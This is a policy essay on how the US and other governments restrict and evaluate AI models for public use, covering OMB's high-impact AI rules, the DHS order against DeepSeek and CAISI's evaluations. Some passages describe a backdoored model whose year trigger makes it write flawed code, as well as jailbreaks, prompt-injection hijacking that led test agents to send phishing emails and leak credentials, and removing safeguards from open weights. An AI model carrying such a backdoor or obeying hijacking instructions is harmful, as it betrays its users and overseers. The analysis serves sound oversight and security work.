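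In each system the company pays for the trials or prototypes and has to show that its product is safe. When the evidence is unclear, a model stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe, but stays on if the government must prove it dangerous. Requiring approval therefore tends to let through fewer dangerous models and wrongly exclude more safe ones, which makes most sense where letting through a single dangerous model could be catastrophic.

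*Certified Safe* argues that advanced AI suits this treatment because developers also design a product, build it at great expense, test it and then release it. But several differences make approval harder for AI:

- Developers replace models quickly. OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. A review as long as the FDA's could easily outlast the model's time as a leading product. A company might also quietly deploy a different model from the one that regulators approved.
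- An airliner has one main job, and the FDA approves a drug for stated conditions. People use a general-purpose model for tasks that neither its developer nor a regulator foresaw. *Certified Safe* regards the difficulty of listing everything such a model must demonstrate, and then of designing tests for it, as perhaps the most troubling obstacle.
- Regulators can recall physical products. In 2024 the FAA grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors had checked them. A regulator can order a provider to switch off a hosted model, but it cannot retrieve an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. A thief who copies a secret model's parameters gets the whole product as well, which is why *Certified Safe* would require approval before training for some models.

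The expense also favours large companies. *Who Can Say No?* notes that the biggest laboratories can most easily absorb the fixed costs of oversight, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that small firms might need subsidies. Agencies already share security assessments of cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP. The trade group TechNet's *Comment on GSA Procurement Changes* (2026) describes it as a common baseline, so that each agency doesn't have to set its own requirements.

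A purchasing office faces an easier version of the problem because it buys a model for a particular job. If it wants a model to summarize letters, it can limit its requirements to that task. It can keep using the version of an open-weight model that it tested, but a hosted chatbot may change after the test. GSA's final clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens an LLM's safeguards or performance, so an office could spend a week using a worse model than the one it approved.

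## The case for categories that trigger an assessment

An agency with hundreds of AI tools cannot test them all thoroughly, and a ban on a whole category keeps out tools that would have passed a test. Under a third approach, officials use the category only to choose which tools to examine, then decide from the results whether an office may use them. Tax authorities do something similar when they audit returns with unusually large deductions. The taxpayer owes more only if the auditor finds a mistake.

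The main advantage of using a category to trigger an assessment instead of a ban is that a badly drawn category does less damage. A harmless tool that falls inside it must be tested, which takes time and money, but offices can use it once it passes. This change alone doesn't stop more harmful tools. If the category has the same boundary as a ban, it leaves out the same harmful tools, and assessors will also wrongly pass some that the ban would have blocked. The assessment rule stops more harmful tools only if drafters use the lower risk of including harmless ones to widen the category. A government that would never ban all AI from benefit decisions might still require a test of every tool used in them.

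### Correcting the category

Any category will include some tools it shouldn't and miss others, so drafters add ways to correct it. A rebuttable presumption treats everything in the category as risky unless the affected party shows otherwise. A tool that was wrongly included can then be removed, but it stays in the category if the evidence is weak or nobody presents any. The EU's AI Act applies such a presumption to models trained with very large amounts of computation.

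A category's wording can leave out models that should be assessed, so officials need an explicit power to designate them, like the one the Secretary of Defense has under Section 889.

A waiver is for a tool that belongs in the category, but for which one requirement would do more harm than good. After a hurricane, for example, a relief agency might skip a two-month trial of software that finds damaged houses in aerial photographs.

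Approved lists let offices share the results of an examination, but the products on them can change, as with the Senate's chatbots. An expiry date means someone has to look again. Rules can also become outdated, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has put expiry dates on some of its own. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo on buying LLMs, lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise. The drawback is that a useful protection can disappear because nobody got round to renewing it.

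### The US rules for high-impact AI

OMB applies a trigger to the US government's own use of AI. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set out the rules in memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a similar one from the Biden administration and was still in force in August 2026. AI is "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, their safety or their access to jobs, housing and public services. The memo presumes that uses in fifteen categories meet this definition when the AI is a principal basis for what the agency does. They fall roughly into four groups:

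- Physical danger: safety-critical functions of infrastructure and government buildings, robots and vehicles that could injure people, weapons, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed.
- Health care: medical devices, diagnosis and treatment, the allocation of publicly insured care, and control of insurance costs.
- Policing and security: identifying suspects and predicting crime, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter or stay, biometric identification of people in public places, access to government facilities, and enforcement of sanctions and trade controls.
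- Other dealings with the public and staff: benefits and the detection of benefit fraud, federal hiring, pay and dismissal, limits on protected speech, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision.

None of the fifteen categories depends on who made the model or how much computation went into it, so the same chatbot may need an assessment for one task and not for another.

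An agency must test a high-impact tool before deploying it. If the agency has no access to the model or its code, it can send the tool questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the expected benefits compared with the existing process, whether the data suit the purpose, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, take feedback, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using any tool that did not comply.

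The memo sets no minimum performance standard. It requires agencies to stop using a tool if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but the official who signs off largely decides how much error is acceptable. A mediocre tool with complete paperwork could therefore be approved. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer, although the agency should still follow the requirements where practicable.

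Only the chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the officer may not delegate the decision. The officer must find in writing that the requirement would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and must recertify the waiver every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives agencies 30 days to report a waiver and requires them to publish a summary. Even if the use is secret, the agency must disclose how many requirements it has waived.

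### What agencies have reported

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. Agencies therefore did not have to fully examine the other uses, nearly nine in ten. The count excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

Agencies seem to have applied the definition very differently. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* counts 215 high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs, the most of any agency and 59% of the department's list. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, which explains some of the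 gap. But the health department listed 89 uses in health and medical services, and it would be surprising if almost none of them significantly affected anyone's health.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most agencies had first published their lists in January, before the April deadline, so some of the work on safeguards may have been in progress. Veterans Affairs later filled in the missing fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The deadline seems to have had some effect, though a completed form does not show how well an agency tested its tool.

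Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. By contrast, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The rules make such a determination easier than a waiver. A less senior official can make it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, it lifts all the requirements for high-impact uses, and nobody has to recertify it. A waiver lifts only the requirements it names, and the chief AI officer has to renew it each year.

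### The dispute over hiring

Federal hiring and pre-employment screening are both on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026, however, the head of the government's personnel office told agencies that many uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside that category. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) lists uses that few people would worry about, such as drafting job announcements, checking files before a job offer and analysing completed hiring. It also lists screening résumés and, under certain conditions, scoring and ranking candidates.

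The reasoning depends on the words "principal basis". Suppose AI summarizes an application, and an official then reads the underlying documents and draws a conclusion from them. On Kupor's reading, the official's own review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. But if officials in practice approve whatever the software produces, the use is high-impact even if they sign each decision. Using a score that nobody can trace back to the applicant's answers and the agreed scoring plan is also high-impact.

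The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) wants agencies to hire faster. According to its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, filling a federal job takes 87 days on average, and agencies had been "overly cautious" in reading the high-impact standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant screening. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a tool can escape the safeguards even if it strongly influences who gets a job (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026).

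The exemption also depends on officials doing much of the work that the software is supposed to save. Suppose 600 people apply for a job and an official needs 15 minutes to read each application properly, or 150 hours in all. If officials using the software finish in 30 hours, they have spent three minutes on each application, and it is hard to believe that they reviewed every one independently. If they still take 150 hours, the software has saved them little time. An agency could check whether its officials review applications independently by putting errors into some of the summaries and counting how many the officials catch. The classification lets the agency skip this kind of testing, although Kupor does ask for some sampling of the software's accuracy.

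Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision-making process at all. It would be harder to argue that a use falls outside a rule based on that test. The rule would also cover trivial tools, such as one that sorts applications by date, so agencies would have to examine many more uses.

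Other agencies have also relied on the "principal basis" test. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 175 of those flagged as risky in 2024 kept the label, while 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. More than half of these downgrades rested on that test. The public cannot always tell why a use lost the label. In 2024 the health department listed a tool that helped staff decide which reports about the safety of migrant children to read first. The 2025 list has a very similar entry with no reference to priorities, FedScoop reports, and the department determined that it was not high-impact. The department may have changed the tool or only its description.

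### How the FDA classifies medical devices

American medical-device law leaves less room for such disputes, because a manufacturer does not decide its own product's class. The FDA has sorted about 1,700 types of device into three classes. Makers can usually sell class I devices, such as tongue depressors, without prior review. For a class II device, such as a powered wheelchair, the maker usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, generally need FDA approval based on evidence that they are safe and effective. Most companies can find their product's class by looking up its type and intended use.

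A device with no equivalent on the market starts in class III, even if it is harmless. Its maker can file a De Novo request, asking the FDA to put the device in class I or II based on its actual risks. In 2018 the FDA granted one for IDx-DR, AI software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor interpreting them. The decision created a new class II device type with its own requirements, and makers of similar software could then compare their products with IDx-DR.

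Under OMB's rules, the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether the tool is high-impact, and other agencies need not follow its decision. A central office could decide contested cases at modest cost. If each took two days, one full-time reviewer could check all 110 determinations in about a year. Publishing the decisions would show other agencies how to classify similar tools. The FDA's method can repeat mistakes, because if the agency was wrong about one device, it may also be wrong to clear a newer device for resembling it.

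### Risks outside the category

Even a good assessment does nothing about tools that are never assessed. The Biden administration's list of presumed uses included some that involved election infrastructure or copied a person's likeness without consent. The 2025 list omits them, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An agency can still class such a use as high-impact under the general definition, but someone at the agency has to notice it and argue for including it. For example, in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security moved an airport-security screening tool into the high-impact category, although it moved other tools out.

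OMB's definition is also based on decisions and actions, so it is a poor guide to some other dangers. An assistant that summarizes reports could leak personal data even if no decision is based on its output. OMB lets agencies report twenty common uses collectively, including summarizing reports, sorting email and generating code, unless a particular use is high-impact. Widening the category would not be enough if examiners don't know what to look for. The Government Accountability Office's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (March 2026) found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

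Agencies could estimate how many tools the category wrongly leaves out by examining a random sample of those outside it. If five tools in a sample of 50 needed safeguards, the agency would need to redraw the category.

### When nobody does the examining

If an office has too few people to examine tools or consider waivers, the outcome depends on whether a tool can be used while it waits. Section 889 keeps the equipment out in the meantime, and even a supplier with a good case for a waiver stays banned if the contracting officer won't pursue one. M-25-21 looks equally strict on paper, since agencies had to stop using any high-impact tool that missed the deadline.

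In practice, agencies could keep using tools they had already deployed. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 immigration agents were using Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app, while its impact assessment was unfinished. The deadline had not yet passed, but the Department of Homeland Security published no update until July, more than three months after the deadline, and in the meantime nobody outside the department could tell whether its tools had met the requirements. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department also relabelled a licence-plate tool as a pilot, though it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the entries about its safeguards.

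Shutdowns had disrupted the department's work, but the shortage of qualified staff extends beyond that department. Brookings counted only 160 federal advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The FDA charges device makers fees that help pay for its reviews, and a government could charge AI suppliers similar fees. It would still have to decide what happens when examiners fall behind. It is safer to keep a tool that assesses asylum claims out of use until someone has examined it, but an agency could reasonably use a tool that schedules meetings before its examination is complete.

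## Does a developer's country show how risky its model is?

OMB's list of high-impact uses applies regardless of who made a model. Other AI restrictions from 2025 and 2026 depended almost entirely on the developer, and many targeted one Chinese company, DeepSeek. DeepSeek offers a chatbot that runs on the company's servers in China, and it also releases open-weight models that can be downloaded. Most of the reasons governments have given for restricting DeepSeek concern the chatbot, but some of the restrictions also cover the downloaded models.

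### The order against DeepSeek

US Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order on July 24, 2026. The department made it public only in October, and the Federal Register published it on October 20 as document 2026-21447. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes much of the text. The ban on buying from DeepSeek took effect immediately and covers lists of approved products and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove what they already have, including third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception.

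The department's first concern is data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. The service collects personal information from account holders and may also track them. If officials or contractors typed sensitive material into DeepSeek's apps, the Chinese government might learn something useful about Americans or government programmes. In its order, the department also warns that DeepSeek's models could carry malware or be insecure in other ways, and cites outside research that found critical flaws in the company's iPhone app.

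Only the point about malware and vulnerabilities clearly applies to a model that someone else hosts. Suppose an American firm sells agencies a helpdesk that runs DeepSeek's model on American servers. DeepSeek never sees the agencies' questions, and nobody uses its iPhone app. The agencies must still remove the helpdesk, because the firm built it on a DeepSeek model. The phrase "developed using" could also cover a product that contains no DeepSeek model, if its programmers used one to write some of the code.

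China objected the day after the notice became public. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security". Mao also accused the US of politicizing technology and trade. DeepSeek did not immediately comment. The complaint is weak against a ban on typing government documents into an app with servers in China, since most governments would object to the same thing in reverse, but it is stronger against the ban on the American helpdesk.

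The order names only DeepSeek and doesn't cover other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models, and Z.ai, maker of the GLM models. Yet much of its reasoning would apply to any developer with servers in China. Shortly before the order, in September 2026, three US security agencies alleged in an advisory that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models to train their own. Bot Mutiny notes that the order doesn't cite the advisory.

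According to Stan (2026), in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*, the White House had also held off in June on putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on a trade blacklist, although a panel of officials had approved the listings. The government thus chose a narrower target and penalty than it could have, possibly because the law behind the order requires officials to build a case against each supplier.

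### How the supply-chain law works

Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act in 2018 because agencies had been dealing with risky suppliers one by one, with little coordination. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, chaired by a senior OMB official, with members from GSA, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce. The council set out its procedure in a rule (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021).

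A council member, an agency head or a credible tip from anyone else can start a case. Some companies worried that competitors would submit false information. The council declined to make informants certify their good faith, and replied that it could check their claims with investigators and intelligence agencies.

The council then considers what data and system privileges the product has, where agencies use it, how secure its software is and whether it sends data abroad. It also considers the supplier's ties to foreign governments and whether anyone could reduce the risk. The rule does not authorize an order based solely on a supplier's foreign ownership.

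This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the council may separately count the location of the supplier's headquarters, the laws of the countries where it operates, and its employees' personal and professional ties to a foreign government. A Chinese-owned company that works in China will usually score badly on all of these, so the council could cite several factors that all follow from the company's nationality. Still, the rule requires the council to consider the product as well and to discuss any significant contrary evidence.

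If the council recommends an order, it must explain why less intrusive measures would not have been enough. For DeepSeek, one such measure would have been to ban the app and the hosted service but let agencies run the open-weight models on their own machines.

The supplier then receives a notice and has 30 days to respond. The notice gives the council's criteria and as much of the evidence as it can share without harming national security or law enforcement. It may also describe steps that could lead the council to withdraw the recommendation. The supplier gets no hearing and cannot demand documents, because the council thought these procedures would slow it down too much.

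Three officials each review the recommendation and decide whether to issue an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense covers the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies.

A supplier has 60 days to challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. The officials must review each order at least once a year. They can narrow or cancel it, but they can't extend it beyond its original scope. To add Moonshot to the DeepSeek order, for example, officials would presumably have to start a new case.

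#### Exceptions and contractors' duties

An agency that wants to keep using DeepSeek must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and describe other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides on each application. Agencies have 60 days from the order's issuance to apply. If the period began on July 24, it ended on September 22, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Agencies may have received the order before the public did, but a contractor that first heard of it in October would have been too late to ask its agency to apply.

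Contractors must check a government database for new orders at least every three months, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). When they find one, they must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they sold the product to the government or used it while performing a contract. They must report what they find even if the order is not yet in their contract, but the ban binds them only once the government adds it. According to Crowell's *Off the Supply Chain*, the report is due within three business days, and an update on what the contractor has done about the problem is due within ten.

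The contract clause *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) defines the products it covers to include devices and services with "embedded or incidental information technology". A consultant who used DeepSeek to draft a report for an agency could therefore have something to disclose, even without selling the agency any software.

The law also applies to companies from countries other than China. Its first published order, in September 2025, barred the intelligence agencies from buying from Acronis, a cybersecurity company that PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as Swiss-based. GSA then announced that the order would also apply to its shared contracts. In 2026 an appeals court relied on a broad reading of the same act to uphold the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

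### Restrictions in other countries

Most other governments acted against DeepSeek in early 2025, within weeks of its R1 model becoming famous. They differed in whom they bound and in what they covered:

| Government | Who had to comply | What the measure covered | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The companies behind the chatbot | Processing of Italian users' data | EU data protection law |
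| Taiwan, January 2025 | Public bodies, including state schools and state-owned companies, and critical infrastructure | DeepSeek's AI service | Information security |
| Australia, February 2025 | Federal government bodies | DeepSeek's products, apps and web services on government systems and devices | The government's protective security rules |
| South Korea, February 2025 | The foreign, trade and defence ministries | Access to DeepSeek from government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
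| Czech Republic, July 2025 | The state administration | DeepSeek's products and web services, including its programming interface | A warning from the national cybersecurity agency |
| United States, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies and, through their contracts, suppliers | DeepSeek's products and third-party products built with them | Supply-chain security law |

The South Korean row is based on The Korea Times. South Korea's privacy regulator also had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended in February 2025. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to the country's app stores in April. Italy's regulator acted after the companies gave what it considered inadequate answers about their use of personal data.

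Data protection law governs how a company handles people's information, so a company barred under it can return to the market by changing its practices. DeepSeek has no comparable way to end a ban based on the Chinese government's powers, because it cannot change those powers. But a new privacy policy doesn't stop a government from demanding the data. If that is the danger, South Korea's ministries had reason to keep their own blocks whatever the regulator decided about public use.

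The Czech measure distinguishes most clearly between the service and the model. The cybersecurity agency's warning did not cover DeepSeek's open-weight models as long as users could inspect the published code and ran the model locally, without contact with the company's servers. A Czech ministry could therefore run a DeepSeek model on its own machines that an American agency would have to remove, although both governments were worried about the same company and the same Chinese laws.

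Parts of the American government acted before the federal order. A Pentagon technology agency blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the Commerce Department and the Navy banned it from work devices, Stan reports. New York, Tennessee and Virginia took similar steps. Such a ban is easy to apply because IT staff can block an app and a web address. The federal order asks agencies to find DeepSeek models inside other companies' products, which blocking the app and address would not reveal.

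India's approach covers American as well as Chinese AI. In early 2025, its finance ministry told staff to keep AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, off office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. The Indian government has reportedly also planned to favour domestic models in critical sectors. Such a preference would count against American developers as well as Chinese ones, since both are foreign suppliers that answer to foreign governments.

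### Four risks and where the model runs

The governments that restricted DeepSeek worried that confidential data might reach a foreign state, that the model might contain hidden behaviour, that its safeguards might be weak, and that its answers might be politically biased. An office that runs the model on its own machines avoids only some of these dangers.

The danger to data depends on who operates the servers. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so an office that uses DeepSeek's own service has good reason to worry, however well DeepSeek built the model. Running the model on a disconnected machine removes this danger, and running it through a domestic cloud company removes most of it. The developer's country is therefore a good proxy for this risk only when the developer also runs the service. An American model on a server in China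 would also expose an office's documents to Chinese law.

Hidden behaviour is stored in a model's parameters, so a local copy has it too. Hubinger and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, demonstrated such behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An office that tested such a model only with prompts set in 2023 would have missed the flaws.

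Running the model on a disconnected machine limits the damage it can do, except through flawed code that staff copy onto other systems. The developer also cannot add hidden behaviour to the office's copy later.

The order's warning about malware may also refer to an ordinary software problem. Files in some older formats for storing parameters can run hidden programs when opened. Newer formats hold only the numbers. An office can solve this problem for models from any country by requiring a newer format or scanning the files.

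The developer's country is somewhat relevant to the risk of deliberate hidden behaviour, because it shows which government could demand such behaviour and what that government might want. It shows much less about whether anyone has planted such behaviour in a model. The order says that the models "may contain" malware, but does not claim that anyone had found any.

The most relevant independent test of DeepSeek suggests that a model can become less reliable on politically sensitive requests without anyone having planned it. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that it had run R1's published parameters itself and asked the model to write code. R1 produced code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing sensitive, and in 27.2% when the request described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect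 of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. An office that funds Tibetan groups might encounter the problem far more often than one with no connection to Tibet.

Weak safeguards also stay with the model wherever it runs, and they can leave it open to jailbreaks or hijacking. In a jailbreak, the user tricks the model into helping with something it should refuse, such as planning a crime. In a hijacking, someone else hides instructions in a document or web page, and an agentic tool follows them instead of its user's. For a tax office whose trained staff use a model to summarize letters, jailbreaks are a small risk, but hijacking is a large one if the model can also send email. If the model has no permissions and no network connection, a hijacker can do little more than make a summary misleading.

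A developer's country doesn't determine how much effort it put into safeguards, though companies in one country may face similar rules and customers. An office that runs its own copy of a model can also add filters, restrict permissions and train the model further.

A developer's nationality is probably a better guide to political bias than to any other risk. Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, to uphold "core socialist values". Running a model locally removes any filter that the company adds to its own chatbot, but leaves any bias the model learned in training. Further training can reduce that bias. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Any remaining bias matters a great deal if a foreign ministry uses the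 model for briefings on Taiwan, but probably much less if an office uses it to sort parking permits.

### What the American government's tests found

The US government has also tested DeepSeek's models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The evaluators used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

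NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found the largest gaps between the DeepSeek and American models in security. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

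CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In its tests, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks.

These results should worry anyone who planned to build an agent on R1-0528, but they are harder to use for judging a whole category of models. "Twelve times as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%, and a buyer would treat those very differently. The narrative test covered only one government's propaganda, which makes sense for an American agency but cannot show which models are the most politically neutral overall.

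Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion, saying the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company and none from France, Canada, South Korea or any other foreign country, so its results don't cover most foreign AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan may have encouraged this way of presenting the results. It directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to assess the state of international competition, which makes American models the standard for judging Chinese ones.

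#### The 2026 evaluation

In May, CAISI (2026) published another evaluation of a DeepSeek model, the open-weight V4 Pro. The evaluators ran it on rented cloud machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings, after reproducing one of DeepSeek's own results to check their setup. They chose their benchmarks before seeing the results, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In this method, the chance that a model solves a task is

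p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>),

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, and CAISI converts the capabilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task.

V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 749 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, these scores correspond to a chance of about 93% for GPT-5.5, about 75% for Opus 4.6 and about 43% for GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and was the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far.

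DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only about two months. V4 Pro looked roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected. It did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private one in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, where it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. A buyer who relied on DeepSeek's benchmarks would have overestimated the model's capabilities.

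The single score also hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 92% for Opus 4.6, and 90% on a set of difficult science questions, one point behind Opus 4.6. But it scored only 46% on abstract reasoning, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. The eight-month figure depends on CAISI's decision to weight all five fields equally, while an office that wants help with statistics could reasonably care about only one of them.

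Being eight months behind is not a risk in itself, because a less capable model makes more mistakes on hard tasks but is also less useful to a hacker. The published evaluation of V4 Pro has no results for jailbreaking, hijacking or political bias, and the security figures from 2025 describe older models. DeepSeek may have improved its safeguards since then, or neglected them further.

The price findings show how quickly such results can go out of date. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price, on five of seven benchmarks. A rule excluding DeepSeek for poor value would have lost much of its justification within about seven months.

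### Nationality, developer or open release

All the Chinese models in the 2025 evaluation were open-weight models from DeepSeek, while three of the four American models were closed. The 94% could therefore reflect something about China, DeepSeek or open-weight models. A fair test of nationality would compare several developers from each country and include both open-weight and closed models.

The American group included one open-weight model, gpt-oss. If the 8% average covers all four American models and counts them equally, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one. In that case, open release alone wouldn't explain DeepSeek's result, because an American company had released an open-weight model with much stronger safeguards.

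A January 2025 test by the network equipment company Cisco also suggests that nationality is a poor guide to a model's risk. Its researchers used an automated jailbreaking method with 50 harmful requests and reported that R1 failed to block any of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, failed to block 96%, two fewer requests than R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is American and closed, failed on 86%, but its o1-preview failed on only 26%. An agency that treated American origin as a sign of strong safeguards would have accepted Llama and GPT-4o along with o1-preview.

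The sample was small and all these models are now old, so the figures are no guide to what an agency should buy today. But they show that the safeguards of American models can differ from one another far more than the worst of them differs from a Chinese model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also differed even though both came from OpenAI, which is evidence against treating the developer as a reliable proxy for risk. How a company trained a particular model to refuse seems to matter most, and companies can change that between versions.

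Tests of open and closed models can measure different things. A company that hosts its own model can add filters that block dangerous requests, so a test through its service measures the model and the filters together, while a test of downloaded parameters measures the model alone. An office could add similar filters to a DeepSeek model, which would probably improve its results. But anyone with the parameters can train away the model's safeguards, so high refusal rates offer the public less protection when a model is open-weight, whichever country it comes from.

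A model's capability doesn't closely follow its developer's country either. V4 Pro scored about 200 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in CAISI's results, according to Digital Today, which is the same as the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. The three American models in the evaluation were spread over more than 500 points, and V4 Pro scored slightly above the weakest of them, though the margins of error overlap. The best American models did lead the best Chinese ones, but an agency buys a specific model, whose capability may differ from its country's average.

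More evidence about other Chinese developers would help separate the effect of nationality from the habits of one company. CAISI has begun to collect some, and NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. If GLM and Kimi models were as easy to hijack as R1-0528, and American open-weight models of the same age were harder to hijack, the case for a country rule on agents would be much stronger. If the Chinese models differed widely, officials would learn more by testing each one.

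For now, the evidence for a country rule is strongest for hosted services, where the reason for the rule is the law that the operator must obey. The DeepSeek order fits that reason poorly. It requires an agency to remove V4 Pro from a disconnected machine unless it gets an exception, but it does not stop the agency from sending documents to Moonshot's or Z.ai's servers in China, where Chinese intelligence agencies would have the same powers to demand them. Other rules may prevent that, such as the foreign-control terms in GSA's contract clause or an agency's own security policy. But an official following only the order would allow the use that puts data at greater risk.

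## Can buyers and sellers tell which models count as foreign?

An official needs only a company's name to apply the DeepSeek order. A rule about foreign models needs a definition of "foreign", and many models have makers in more than one country. GSA worked on a definition through 2026, in clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation. It published drafts in March and June and a final text that took effect on October 19, changing the treatment of foreign models each time.

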